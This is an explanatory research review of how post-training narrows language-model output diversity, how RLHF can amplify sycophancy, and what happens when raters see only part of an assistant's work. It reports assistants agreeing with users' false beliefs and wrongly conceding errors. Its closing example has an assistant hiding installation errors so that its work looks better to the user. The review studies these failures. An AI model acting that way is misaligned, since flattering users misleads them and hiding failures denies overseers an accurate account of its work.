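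*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that common training settings specify a narrow target from the start, so optimising correctly can make a policy collapse. At a β of 0.001, for example, the target in effect contains only one solution. Exact ties in reward cause a different problem. If two programs both pass every test, lowering β does not make the rarer one more likely relative to the other. GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation of the narrow optimum does not require typicality bias. In their account, a tie only preserves the reference model's imbalance, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' account training makes it worse.

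Answers can narrow even when the raters and the reward model make no errors. Whether this narrowing is a fault depends on why raters disagree. If 27% of raters prefer the wrong advice about leftover rice, an assistant should not give that advice 27% of the time, but if 49% prefer the less popular of two jokes, users lose something when the assistant stops telling it.

### How researchers measure variety

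When there are only a few possible answers, researchers can measure variety from their probabilities. Entropy is the average of the negative logarithm of each answer's probability. For the three jokes before training, it is 1.03 nats. Since e^1.03 is 2.8, the model has as much variety as one choosing among 2.8 equally likely jokes. After sharpening with an exponent of 6.7, the equivalent number is 1.2. Banayeeanzade and colleagues divide this number by the number of valid answers, so a model that gives every valid answer equally often scores 1. The jokes' score drops from 0.93 to 0.39.

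*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses the probability that two independent replies to the same prompt match. For the three jokes, this probability rises from 38% to 93%. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* applies the same idea to names across collections of stories, where two randomly chosen characters shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average.

Longer texts almost never match word for word, so researchers compare the meanings of several answers to the same prompt. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers to each prompt and used another model to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. Their main measure is the average distance between these vectors, which is near 0 when all the answers mean the same thing. They also convert the similarities into an effective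 number of different answers, between 1 and 16.

Training can appear to narrow or widen a model's range depending on how variety is measured. In a story-writing task, training lowered a measure of variety in meaning from 0.54 to 0.20 but raised a measure of variety in wording from 0.23 to 0.80. The trained model wrote more similar stories in more varied words, so a count of distinct phrases alone would have suggested that its range had grown.

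Measures of variety in meaning count mistakes as variety, so a model that gives a different wrong answer every time scores highly. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone, for tasks where answers can be checked. On a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the loss of variety remained. On mathematics problems 57–64% remained, and on two sets of programming problems 38% and less than 10%. On the second programming set, most of the variety that training removed was therefore mistakes.

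### Which stage of training loses the variety

Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier studies that trace the loss of variety to different training stages: DPO for storytelling, the reward stage for creative tasks and, for reasoning, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. To compare the stages, they used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, from summaries and programming to stories and contested questions.

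The "Think" and "Instruct" models went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The Think models learned to reason at length before answering, while the Instruct models learned to answer directly. The third line of models, "RL-Zero", went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety of meanings.

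| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both of the first two lines, supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety. The Instruct figure combines a loss and a partial recovery, because those models started from the Think model, which had already lost 62%, and further fine-tuning on broader examples restored 24 points. The Think examples came from two teacher models and the Instruct examples from more sources, so Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the narrower data caused the steeper loss. But the two lines also differed in other ways, and nobody varied the number of teachers separately.

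DPO removed far more variety from the Instruct models, which had more left before that stage. They lost 23 points, over a third of what remained, so preference training can narrow a model considerably. But the preference pairs were synthetic or judged by a GPT model, so this loss can't be attributed directly to human raters' taste for familiar text. A model judge's preference for predictable text could have contributed.

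Most of the loss of variety in story writing came before preference training, although Zhang and colleagues' theory should apply best to creative writing, where many stories are equally good. In the story-writing task, variety fell from 0.540 in the base model to 0.276 after the Instruct model's supervised fine-tuning, 0.225 after DPO and 0.202 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 78% of the total loss in the Instruct model and 88% in the Think model.

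This doesn't fully rule out a role for preference training. The teachers, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had already been through post-training. If that narrowed the range of their answers, the student could have learned the same narrowness from their examples. A bias among the teachers' raters would then appear as a loss of variety during the student's fine-tuning. The experiment can't distinguish this from narrowness with other causes.

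The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety despite having no KL penalty. This is consistent with the theories about optimisation, which describe where training ends up if it continues to the optimum, because these models were still far from it. They solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model, so some of the variety they kept consisted of mistakes.

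Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering was restricting the Think models' answers. They concluded that suppressing the reasoning did not restore variety on any task, so the collapse must lie in the model's weights. However, their detailed results show that variety rose from 0.091 to 0.220 on news summaries, most of the way back to the base model's 0.279, and doubled on summaries of Reddit posts. The quality of the summaries dropped sharply, so the added variety may have little value. The conclusion holds on most other tasks.

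### Narrow examples and fixed formats

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to assign high probability to example answers. If those answers cover few subjects or styles, a model that fits them well will also have a narrow range, regardless of what raters prefer. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with stories that begin "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled each story's setting, genre, main character's name and five other features, and the researchers computed the entropy of the labels.

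Larger base models in the Qwen and Llama families generated more varied stories than smaller ones, but this trend mostly reversed in the assistants built from them. The released assistants had also been through other training stages, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models themselves. The better a model fitted the fine-tuning data, the less varied its stories were, and adding examples reduced variety further. Larger models can fit the data more closely, which would explain why they lose more variety.

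*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* seems to report the opposite, since more examples brought variety closer to the human level. Its argument starts from the errors of small samples. Suppose people answer a question "yes" and "no" equally often, so two answers match half the time. If a model copies the frequencies in a sample of two answers, half of all such samples will contain the same answer twice, and the model will then always give that answer. Averaged over all samples of two, the model's answers match 75% of the time. A model can also be too varied if it starts with a wide spread of unlikely answers and has not yet learned to drop them.

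The experiments found both too much repetition and too little. Before fine-tuning, three of four small assistants repeated survey answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents did. On programming problems, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the survey ratios close to 1 and moved the programming ratios, both high and low, towards 1.

The two studies agree once we account for their training data, because a fine-tuned model ends up about as varied as its examples. Survey answers from thousands of people vary much more than the usual example answers for assistants. Examples can also give a model a habit even if no rater favoured it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

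The chat format may also contribute. Assistants receive each message inside a template, with fixed markers showing where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. During fine-tuning, the model sees those markers only beside assistant-style answers, so they may come to prompt a standard kind of reply. Karouzos and colleagues, Springer and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all cite work by Yun and colleagues that links templates to a loss of variety. The Olmo experiment doesn't test this explanation, because suppressing a model's reasoning leaves the rest of the template in place.

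### When a narrow range harms users

A narrow range of answers is a problem when one person asks for several stories, or when many people ask for one and all receive much the same. It does no harm when a user asks how many grams are in a kilogram, and it does not necessarily hurt someone who wants a single story. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the stories' variety had fallen by 63%.

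Variety also matters when a model gets several attempts at a hard problem. On a set of programming problems, the final Think model solved 87.7% at the first attempt and the Instruct model 81.2%. With 16 attempts, the Instruct model solved 98.2% and the Think model 95.7%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the reversal to the Think model's near-identical solutions, since an attempt that repeats an earlier mistake also fails.

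Majority voting, which here means taking the most common of 16 answers, shows the same limit. It raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by 0.4. The Think model had far less room to improve, but the researchers found that, among models of similar accuracy, those with more varied correct answers gained more from voting. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception. A user who asks such a question again and gets the same reply may take the repetition as evidence that the reply is correct.

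On contested questions, a narrow range of answers can hide reasonable disagreement. The Think model lost 78% of its variety on prompts from PRISM, a dataset that includes conversations about values and controversial subjects. The measure doesn't show which views disappeared, or whether the answers still covered several views in similar language. An answer that sets out both sides could serve a user better than 16 answers that each take one side, but it would score as less varied.

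### How much variety prompting recovers

If training had only sharpened the distribution, users could in principle reverse it by raising each answer's probability to the power 1/(1 + α/β), which would restore the reference model's proportions among equally good answers. The nearest available control is raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities of the next token. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found across 14 models that this works badly. Valid and invalid tokens are mixed together further down the ranking, so much of the probability removed from the most likely tokens goes to ones that lead to invalid answers, and the damage builds up with every token. Their result doesn't disprove the sharpening theory, because flattening each token's probabilities is different from flattening those of whole answers.

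Zhang and colleagues propose a prompting method called verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A collapsed model still gives its most likely response, but the most likely response to this request is a list of different jokes. Zhang and colleagues argue that the stated probabilities can approximate the distribution the base model learned. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet stated for US states, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

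In creative writing, they report that the method produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary prompts and recovers about two-thirds of the base model's variety. More capable models benefited more. However, the method changes two things at once, because the model has to write several answers together and give their probabilities. Asking for a plain list makes only the first change.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared asking for all possible answers with and without probabilities. They put the request either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. The system-prompt version with probabilities was the original verbalized-sampling prompt. They measured coverage, which is the total quality of the distinct answers relative to the best possible score.

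| Questions and model | List in user's message | With probabilities | List in system prompt | With probabilities (original method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few possible answers, Llama 8B | 88.6% | 89.8% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| Few possible answers, GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Open-ended, Llama 8B | 26.1% | 23.8% | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| Open-ended, GPT-4o | 24.8% | 19.6% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

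The first two rows are for 50 answers per question and the last two for 200. A plain list in the user's message beat the original method in all four comparisons. Adding probabilities helped a little when the request was in the system prompt, but made results worse in three of four cases when it was in the user's message. Most of the gain in coverage seems to come from asking for many answers.

The test used only two models, both much less capable than the best of 2026, and Zhang and colleagues found larger gains in stronger models. Coverage also doesn't measure how often each answer appears, so the test can't show whether stated probabilities help a model imitate a realistic distribution, as in the example of the states. Zhang and colleagues' theory predicts that a plain list will spread evenly over the possible answers, which is ideal for coverage.

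Asking for a list of answers increases variety but lowers quality. Liu and colleagues, choosing a model at random for each question, got 14 distinct answers out of 50 when they asked for one at a time and 28 when they asked for all of them in a list. The average quality score from a reward model fell from 4.9 to 3.7, and answers later in a list were worse. Even with the list prompt, GPT-5.4 gave only 27 distinct answers out of 50. In Springer and colleagues' tests, asking for several stories at once raised variety, but the assistants' stories were still less varied than those of their base models.

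*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports a larger recovery in a study of 20 models and more than 44,000 stories. Each model wrote a story with placeholders for the names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities. This alone reduced the chance that two characters shared a name by 89% on average. Keeping count of the names already used and avoiding the common ones brought the total reduction to 95%. Banning names known to be overused had mostly moved the repetition to other names. The study did not test asking for five sets of names without probabilities, so it can't show whether the probabilities mattered.

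These results show that much of the missing variety is still in the model. An assistant that always tells the same coffee joke can usually produce others, so training has changed how it responds to a request for one joke more than which jokes it can produce. That is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' explanation, but also with its rivals. Fine-tuning on narrow examples or magnifying a 51% majority could also make one joke dominate while leaving the others available on request. Asking for a list also creates some variety in itself, because the model's earlier jokes are in its context and the prompt asks for different ones. Recovering variety through prompting therefore can't show that typicality bias caused the collapse.

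## How a preference for agreement becomes sycophancy

If 51% of raters prefer an answer, optimisation can make a model give it almost every time, and it can magnify a slight preference for agreement in the same way. But agreement is often right, for example when a user plans to throw out rice that stood on the counter overnight. A preference for agreement produces sycophancy only if it extends to users who are wrong, and the evidence on how often it does is mixed.

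### Sycophancy in five early assistants

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When asked to comment on poems, arguments and mathematics solutions, the assistants were more positive about the same text if the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and less positive if the user claimed to dislike it. When the user doubted a correct answer and asked "Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. If the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked directly.

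All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices between two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and how well they matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

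Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a win. But no feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also improved that chance. The regression didn't separate true beliefs from false ones, so part of the measured effect of matching the user's beliefs may have come from responses that agreed with users who were right.

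Optimising against the reward model used for Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. As best-of-n sampling increased to 32 draws, the selected responses became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a wrong attribution. But wrong attributions and biased feedback became more common during reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had probably contributed.

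In a final experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions. The Claude 2 reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure probably overstates how strongly the model favours agreement, because the bare corrections gave no reasons, while each sycophantic response was the one a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096 samples. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, so some may have believed the false answer.

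### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer a theory of when optimisation makes a model more sycophantic. They consider a prompt that expresses a false belief and divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), up to the constant Z. In the notation used here (their β is the inverse), the change in the share of agreeing responses is

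Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

where A is 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for one that corrects, and the covariance is taken over the reference model's responses. The covariance is positive when agreeing responses are over-represented among those with high rewards. Optimisation then increases agreement, and otherwise it reduces agreement or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the reference model agrees with the user 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.5 points more than every correction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap means that raters choose the agreeing response only 62% of the time. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5/0.25), or 7.4. The odds rise from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 3.17, or a 76% chance of agreement.

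| Reward gap in favour of agreement | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 41% | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| −0.5 | 21% | 14% | 5% | 0.3% |

The middle row matches Wang and colleagues' finding that sycophancy hardly changed when their reward models were indifferent to it.

The effect of optimisation also depends on how often the model agrees with the user to begin with. Shapira and colleagues point out that optimisation has almost no effect if the reference model nearly always corrects the user, but this holds only while optimisation is fairly weak. With a reward gap of 0.5 points, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time at β = 0.25, but 60% with the stronger optimisation at β = 0.1.

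Best-of-n works similarly, but only the ranking of the scores matters. If a fraction U of the reference model's responses score no higher than a given response, best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by n × U^(n−1). With 16 draws, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, while a median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Agreement therefore increases if agreeing responses are common near the top of the ranking, even if most of them score badly.

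When scores vary within each group, the difference between the two averages predicts the direction of change only for weak optimisation. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually tactful and clear, score 3. Agreeing responses then score 0.85 points higher on average. At β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 37%, but under the stronger optimisation of β = 0.5 it falls to 13%, because the policy concentrates on the excellent corrections. The same reward model can therefore make a policy more or less sycophantic depending on how hard developers optimise, which may partly explain the mixed results with Claude 2.

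### Why winning most comparisons is not enough

Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing responses do not always have a higher average reward than corrections, even when raters usually prefer agreement. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds with which they prefer an agreeing response to a correction. Log-odds have no lower limit, so a few comparisons in which raters strongly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer agreement.

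For example, suppose a user insists that reheating makes leftover rice safe. Nine in ten agreeing responses are mild, and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The other tenth add that the rice would be fine for a baby, and raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall, but the reward model scores them slightly lower than a correction on average. A 60% win rate corresponds to a score of +0.41 relative to a correction, and a 1% win rate to −4.60, so the average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09.

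This matters less in practice, because a negative average gap guarantees a fall in agreement only when optimisation is very weak. In the rice example, agreement rises from 30% to 37% at β = 1, because the policy can drop the remark about the baby and keep the mild agreement. The win rate would have been a better guide here than the average gap.

Another exception arises when the reward model cannot represent the raters' preferences exactly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the raters' preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07. They prove that this reversal cannot happen if the raters' preference for agreement is large enough compared with the reward model's average error.

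### Reward models given agreeing and correcting answers

To see how often reward models favour agreement in practice, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests. The user tentatively suggested an answer in some prompts and doubted the assistant's first answer in others. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses by telling the model to support the user's position and 64 by telling it to be accurate and correct the user. They scored all 128 with open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons.

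The agreeing responses had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the figure was similar for all the reward models. Corrective responses therefore scored higher on most prompts.

The researchers then applied best-of-n to responses from a different model. As n increased, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward gap had favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Since the same reward model measured the gaps and selected the responses, this mainly shows that its preferences carry over from one model's responses to another's, and provides little evidence about whether those preferences came from the raters. The researchers also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, but they did not link this to the reward gaps of the reward model used to train it.

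Style may account for part of the gaps, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. The instruction for agreeing responses forbade any hint that the user could be wrong, which probably made those responses sound more confident. Reward models tend to score confident responses higher. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that the accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. Also, not every prompt contained a false belief. One asked for the assistant's favourite colour and suggested blue.

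Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy with less interference from style. They selected questions for which a reward model gave the correct option the highest score, then added the user's suggestion to the question. When the suggestion was wrong, the five reward models favoured it 24–63% of the time, and the four that were close to the best available at the time ranged from 24% to 58%. Ignorance of the facts does not explain this result, because the models had scored the correct answers highest without the suggestion. But nobody asked people to judge the same answers, so it is unclear whether raters share the preference.

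### What people chose in three datasets

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta reported in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that people's own choices favour agreement only slightly. They examined three datasets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers played the user. Chatbot Arena contains votes from people trying out chatbots for themselves. In Community Alignment, paid annotators in five countries chose among four responses.

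A model judge graded how agreeable each response was on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. It also labelled the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, so the researchers could separate warranted agreement from what they call inappropriate agreement. The judge matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of 299 test examples.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap in inappropriate agreement (points) |
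|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

The gaps are small partly because so many pairs were tied. Among pairs that differed, people preferred the more agreeable response 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% is about as large as the typicality effect in HelpSteer and has the same weakness, because the comparison does not adjust for other differences in quality.

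The last column is more relevant to sycophancy. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two responses agreed inappropriately, users chose it 55% of the time. When only one challenged the user without good reason, they chose it 26% of the time. A reward model that could not tell whether a claim was true could learn from these choices to score disagreement lower.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also broke the agreeability gap down by the kind of claim the user had made.

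| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user was right, which weakens the simple explanation that sycophancy arises because raters generally like responses that agree with users. But Chatbot Arena's largest gap in the table, +23.4 points, is for invalid claims about morality or relationships, where agreement doesn't help the user. The corresponding gap in Community Alignment is −2.3 points, so annotators there slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

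Some of these groups may have contained little more than 100 pairs, which would make the margin of error about 14 points either way. Even then, the +23.4 gap is too large to be chance, but many of the smaller gaps could be. Two other model judges also found positive overall gaps in all three datasets. However, any two of the judges gave the same verdict on which response in a pair was more agreeable, or that neither was, only 54–61% of the time. If their mistakes were random, the true gaps are probably larger than the measured ones.

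The user's attitude also mattered. When users made valid claims and seemed unwilling to hear criticism, the gap in Chatbot Arena was +21.8 points, compared with +13.4 when they seemed open to it. For invalid claims from users who seemed open to criticism, the gap was −3.5. The stakes had no consistent effect. As they rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

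### Why the two sets of results can both be right

The reward models favoured agreement with false beliefs on about a third of prompts, while people's choices showed hardly any overall preference for inappropriate agreement. These results are compatible, partly because large opposite effects can cancel out in an overall average. Suppose the reward gap in favour of agreement is +0.5 on 35% of prompts and −0.5 on the rest, and the reference model agrees 30% of the time on every prompt. At β = 0.25, agreement rises to 76% on the first group and falls to 5% on the second. The overall rate is still 30%, but users whose misconceptions fall in the first group now get much worse answers.

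Optimisation can also greatly amplify a slight human preference. In HH-RLHF, when only one response agreed inappropriately, crowdworkers preferred it by 8.8 to 6.4, or 58% of the time. If those odds applied to every prompt, a perfect reward model and β = 0.25 would raise inappropriate agreement from 30% to 60%. The same calculation gives 50% for Chatbot Arena and 31% for Community Alignment. These are rough estimates, because the odds surely vary between prompts, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no models on the three datasets.

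A reward model could learn to reward sycophancy from raters who never do, just as it can learn to reward length from raters who only want reasons. Suppose users are right in 80% of a dataset's prompts, and raters always choose the accurate response. Agreeing responses then win 80% of comparisons. A reward model that can't tell which claims are true will fit these choices best by adding 1.39 points for agreement, including agreement with false claims. At β = 0.25, this would raise agreement with false claims from 30% to 99%, and the error would come entirely from the reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention this possibility, and it fits their finding that much of the preference for agreement concerns valid claims. It doesn't fully explain the results of Fein and colleagues, whose reward models favoured agreement with users even on questions the models could answer correctly.

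The main disagreement is over whether the reward gaps reflect what raters want. Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy comes from raters' preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. Their theory supports this for an ideal reward model with unlimited data and capacity. But they measured the gaps in small, real reward models, which could have learned to favour agreement even if raters didn't want it. The Meta results weaken the assumption that raters generally did.

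To settle the question, researchers would need people and reward models to judge the same agreeing and correcting answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues made a similar comparison for flattery and found that the reward models did not favour it more than people did. In the experiment with 266 misconceptions, both the crowdworkers and the reward model usually chose an explained correction, but they became less reliable on harder misconceptions. Neither study suggests that reward models greatly exaggerate people's liking for agreement, but both are small, and flattery is not the same as endorsing a false belief.

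### Rubrics, teacher models and user profiles

Sycophancy can also arise without any human preference for it. In the flattery experiment, models acting as judges chose the more flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Developers who use such a judge in place of human raters may introduce a preference for agreement that people don't share.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a judge's instructions can have this effect. They used a model to search a list of 3,602 values for those likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Another model then wrote a grading rubric for each value. The request for these rubrics did not mention sycophancy, but the one for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison,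 each value had a second rubric that rewarded its opposite.

They trained a small Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, on each rubric for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. For all 20 values, the model trained on the rubric favouring the value agreed inappropriately more often than the one trained on the opposite rubric. The averages were 39.9% and 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for a model trained on a neutral rubric. The average difference between the favouring and opposite rubrics grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. Supportiveness showed the largest difference, at 6.0 points.

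The result was consistent, which makes it good evidence that a rubric can cause sycophancy by accident. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the values for their likely effect. For 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The effect was modest, although it was still growing when training stopped.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference training on neutral data can make a model more sycophantic, depending on which teacher model generated the data. In the test, the model answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, and each answer was then challenged with prompts of varying forcefulness. The measure was how often the model abandoned a correct answer. If sycophancy can transfer this way, an audit that looks for agreeable answers among the preferred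 ones could miss the cause.

Information about the user can make an already trained model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 assistants 3,298 messages from particular fictional users, written to invite agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. Increases across the 14 assistants ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile matching the message.

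A long conversation with personal content also raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when it came from a different fictional user, while an equally long conversation about science, mathematics and programming lowered it by 1.5. The profile had less influence when one of these conversations came between it and the message. The effects are probably smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the messages to suit the profiles, and the information real users reveal about themselves is less tidy.

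The profiles changed the assistants' behaviour without changing their weights, so a sycophantic reply is not by itself evidence of a fault in the preference data. The assistants may still have learned in training to respond to profiles this way. Without a profile, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%, which suggests differences in training matter a great deal. One of the 14 assistants, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded all the responses, including its own, so comparisons between particular assistants are less reliable than the effect of adding a profile.

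### Rating answers to one's own prompts

Raters may favour agreement because they find it kinder to the user, whatever they themselves believe, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues point out that the second reason should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. They conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than training on ratings from independent raters.

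Suppose one person in five believes that reheating makes leftover rice safe, but nine in ten of those who say so in a prompt believe it. If everyone chooses the answer that matches their own belief, independent raters will choose the wrong answer 20% of the time, and the people who wrote the prompts will choose it 90% of the time. For the same pair of answers, a perfect reward model would score the correction 1.39 points higher than the wrong answer if trained on the independent raters' choices, but 2.20 points lower if trained on the prompt writers' choices.

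Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly. The crowdworkers who judged the 266 misconceptions had not written the prompts, which Sharma and colleagues expected would make the judgements more reliable. Some crowdworkers still preferred the sycophantic answers, so using independent raters reduces the problem at best. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 may be a real-world case. The company gave too much weight to short-term preference signals, and withdrew the update because it was sycophantic.

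The Meta results offer only weak support. The large gap for invalid moral claims appeared in only one of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts. But the preferences for agreement overall and for inappropriate agreement were both slightly stronger in HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in their users, subjects and models, any of which could explain the contrast.

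Community Alignment is also an imperfect example of independent rating. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, annotators began some conversations with a prompt from the researchers and others with their own, and they wrote every later message themselves. The responses to the opening message were also unusual, because a model was instructed to write three of them together and make them differ in values. The fourth was an ordinary response from a Llama model. Annotators may have cared more about those differences than about how agreeable each response was.

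As a first test, researchers could use this mixture of prompts to compare how often the same annotators chose inappropriately agreeable answers to their own opening prompts and to the supplied ones. Annotators probably write about different subjects from those the researchers chose, so a stricter test would show each annotator's prompt, with the same four responses, to several other people. If the annotators who wrote the prompts chose agreement with a false claim more often than the others did, that would support the conjecture.

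## When raters and users cannot tell whether an answer helped

People usually judge an answer within minutes, but whether it helped can depend on facts they have not checked or on what happens later. A user who reads that reheating makes leftover rice safe may give the answer a thumbs-up straight away, but any food poisoning comes hours later, when the rating is already in the dataset. If the user stays well, that doesn't prove the advice was sound, since people often take risks without being harmed.

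A user who cannot tell whether an answer helped can reward bad advice even without preferring familiar wording or agreement. Someone who wants only to be helped still has to choose the answer that seems more helpful, and that choice is a rater error if the other answer would have helped more.

### What training rewards when raters see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when raters see only some of what an assistant did. In their model, a rater uses the visible evidence, such as a log file, to form beliefs about what happened. The rater then compares two attempts by their expected value under those beliefs and chooses between them according to the Bradley-Terry formula. If the same events always leave the same evidence, a reward model with unlimited data learns these expected values exactly. The optimal policy then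 maximises how good its work looks to the rater, which may differ from how good it is.

In one example, an assistant is meant to install software, and the user sees only the log. The assistant can install the software normally, which produces an error message if the installation fails. It can also suppress error messages during the installation, or skip the installation.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the installation succeeds half the time, and success is worth 3 points to the user. A failure with an error message is worth −1. A hidden failure is worth −2, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Skipping the installation is worth 0. An empty log could mean that the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. The user puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, and so values an empty log at 0.2 × (−2), or −0.4.

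| What the assistant does | Real average value | How good it looks on average |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.4 |

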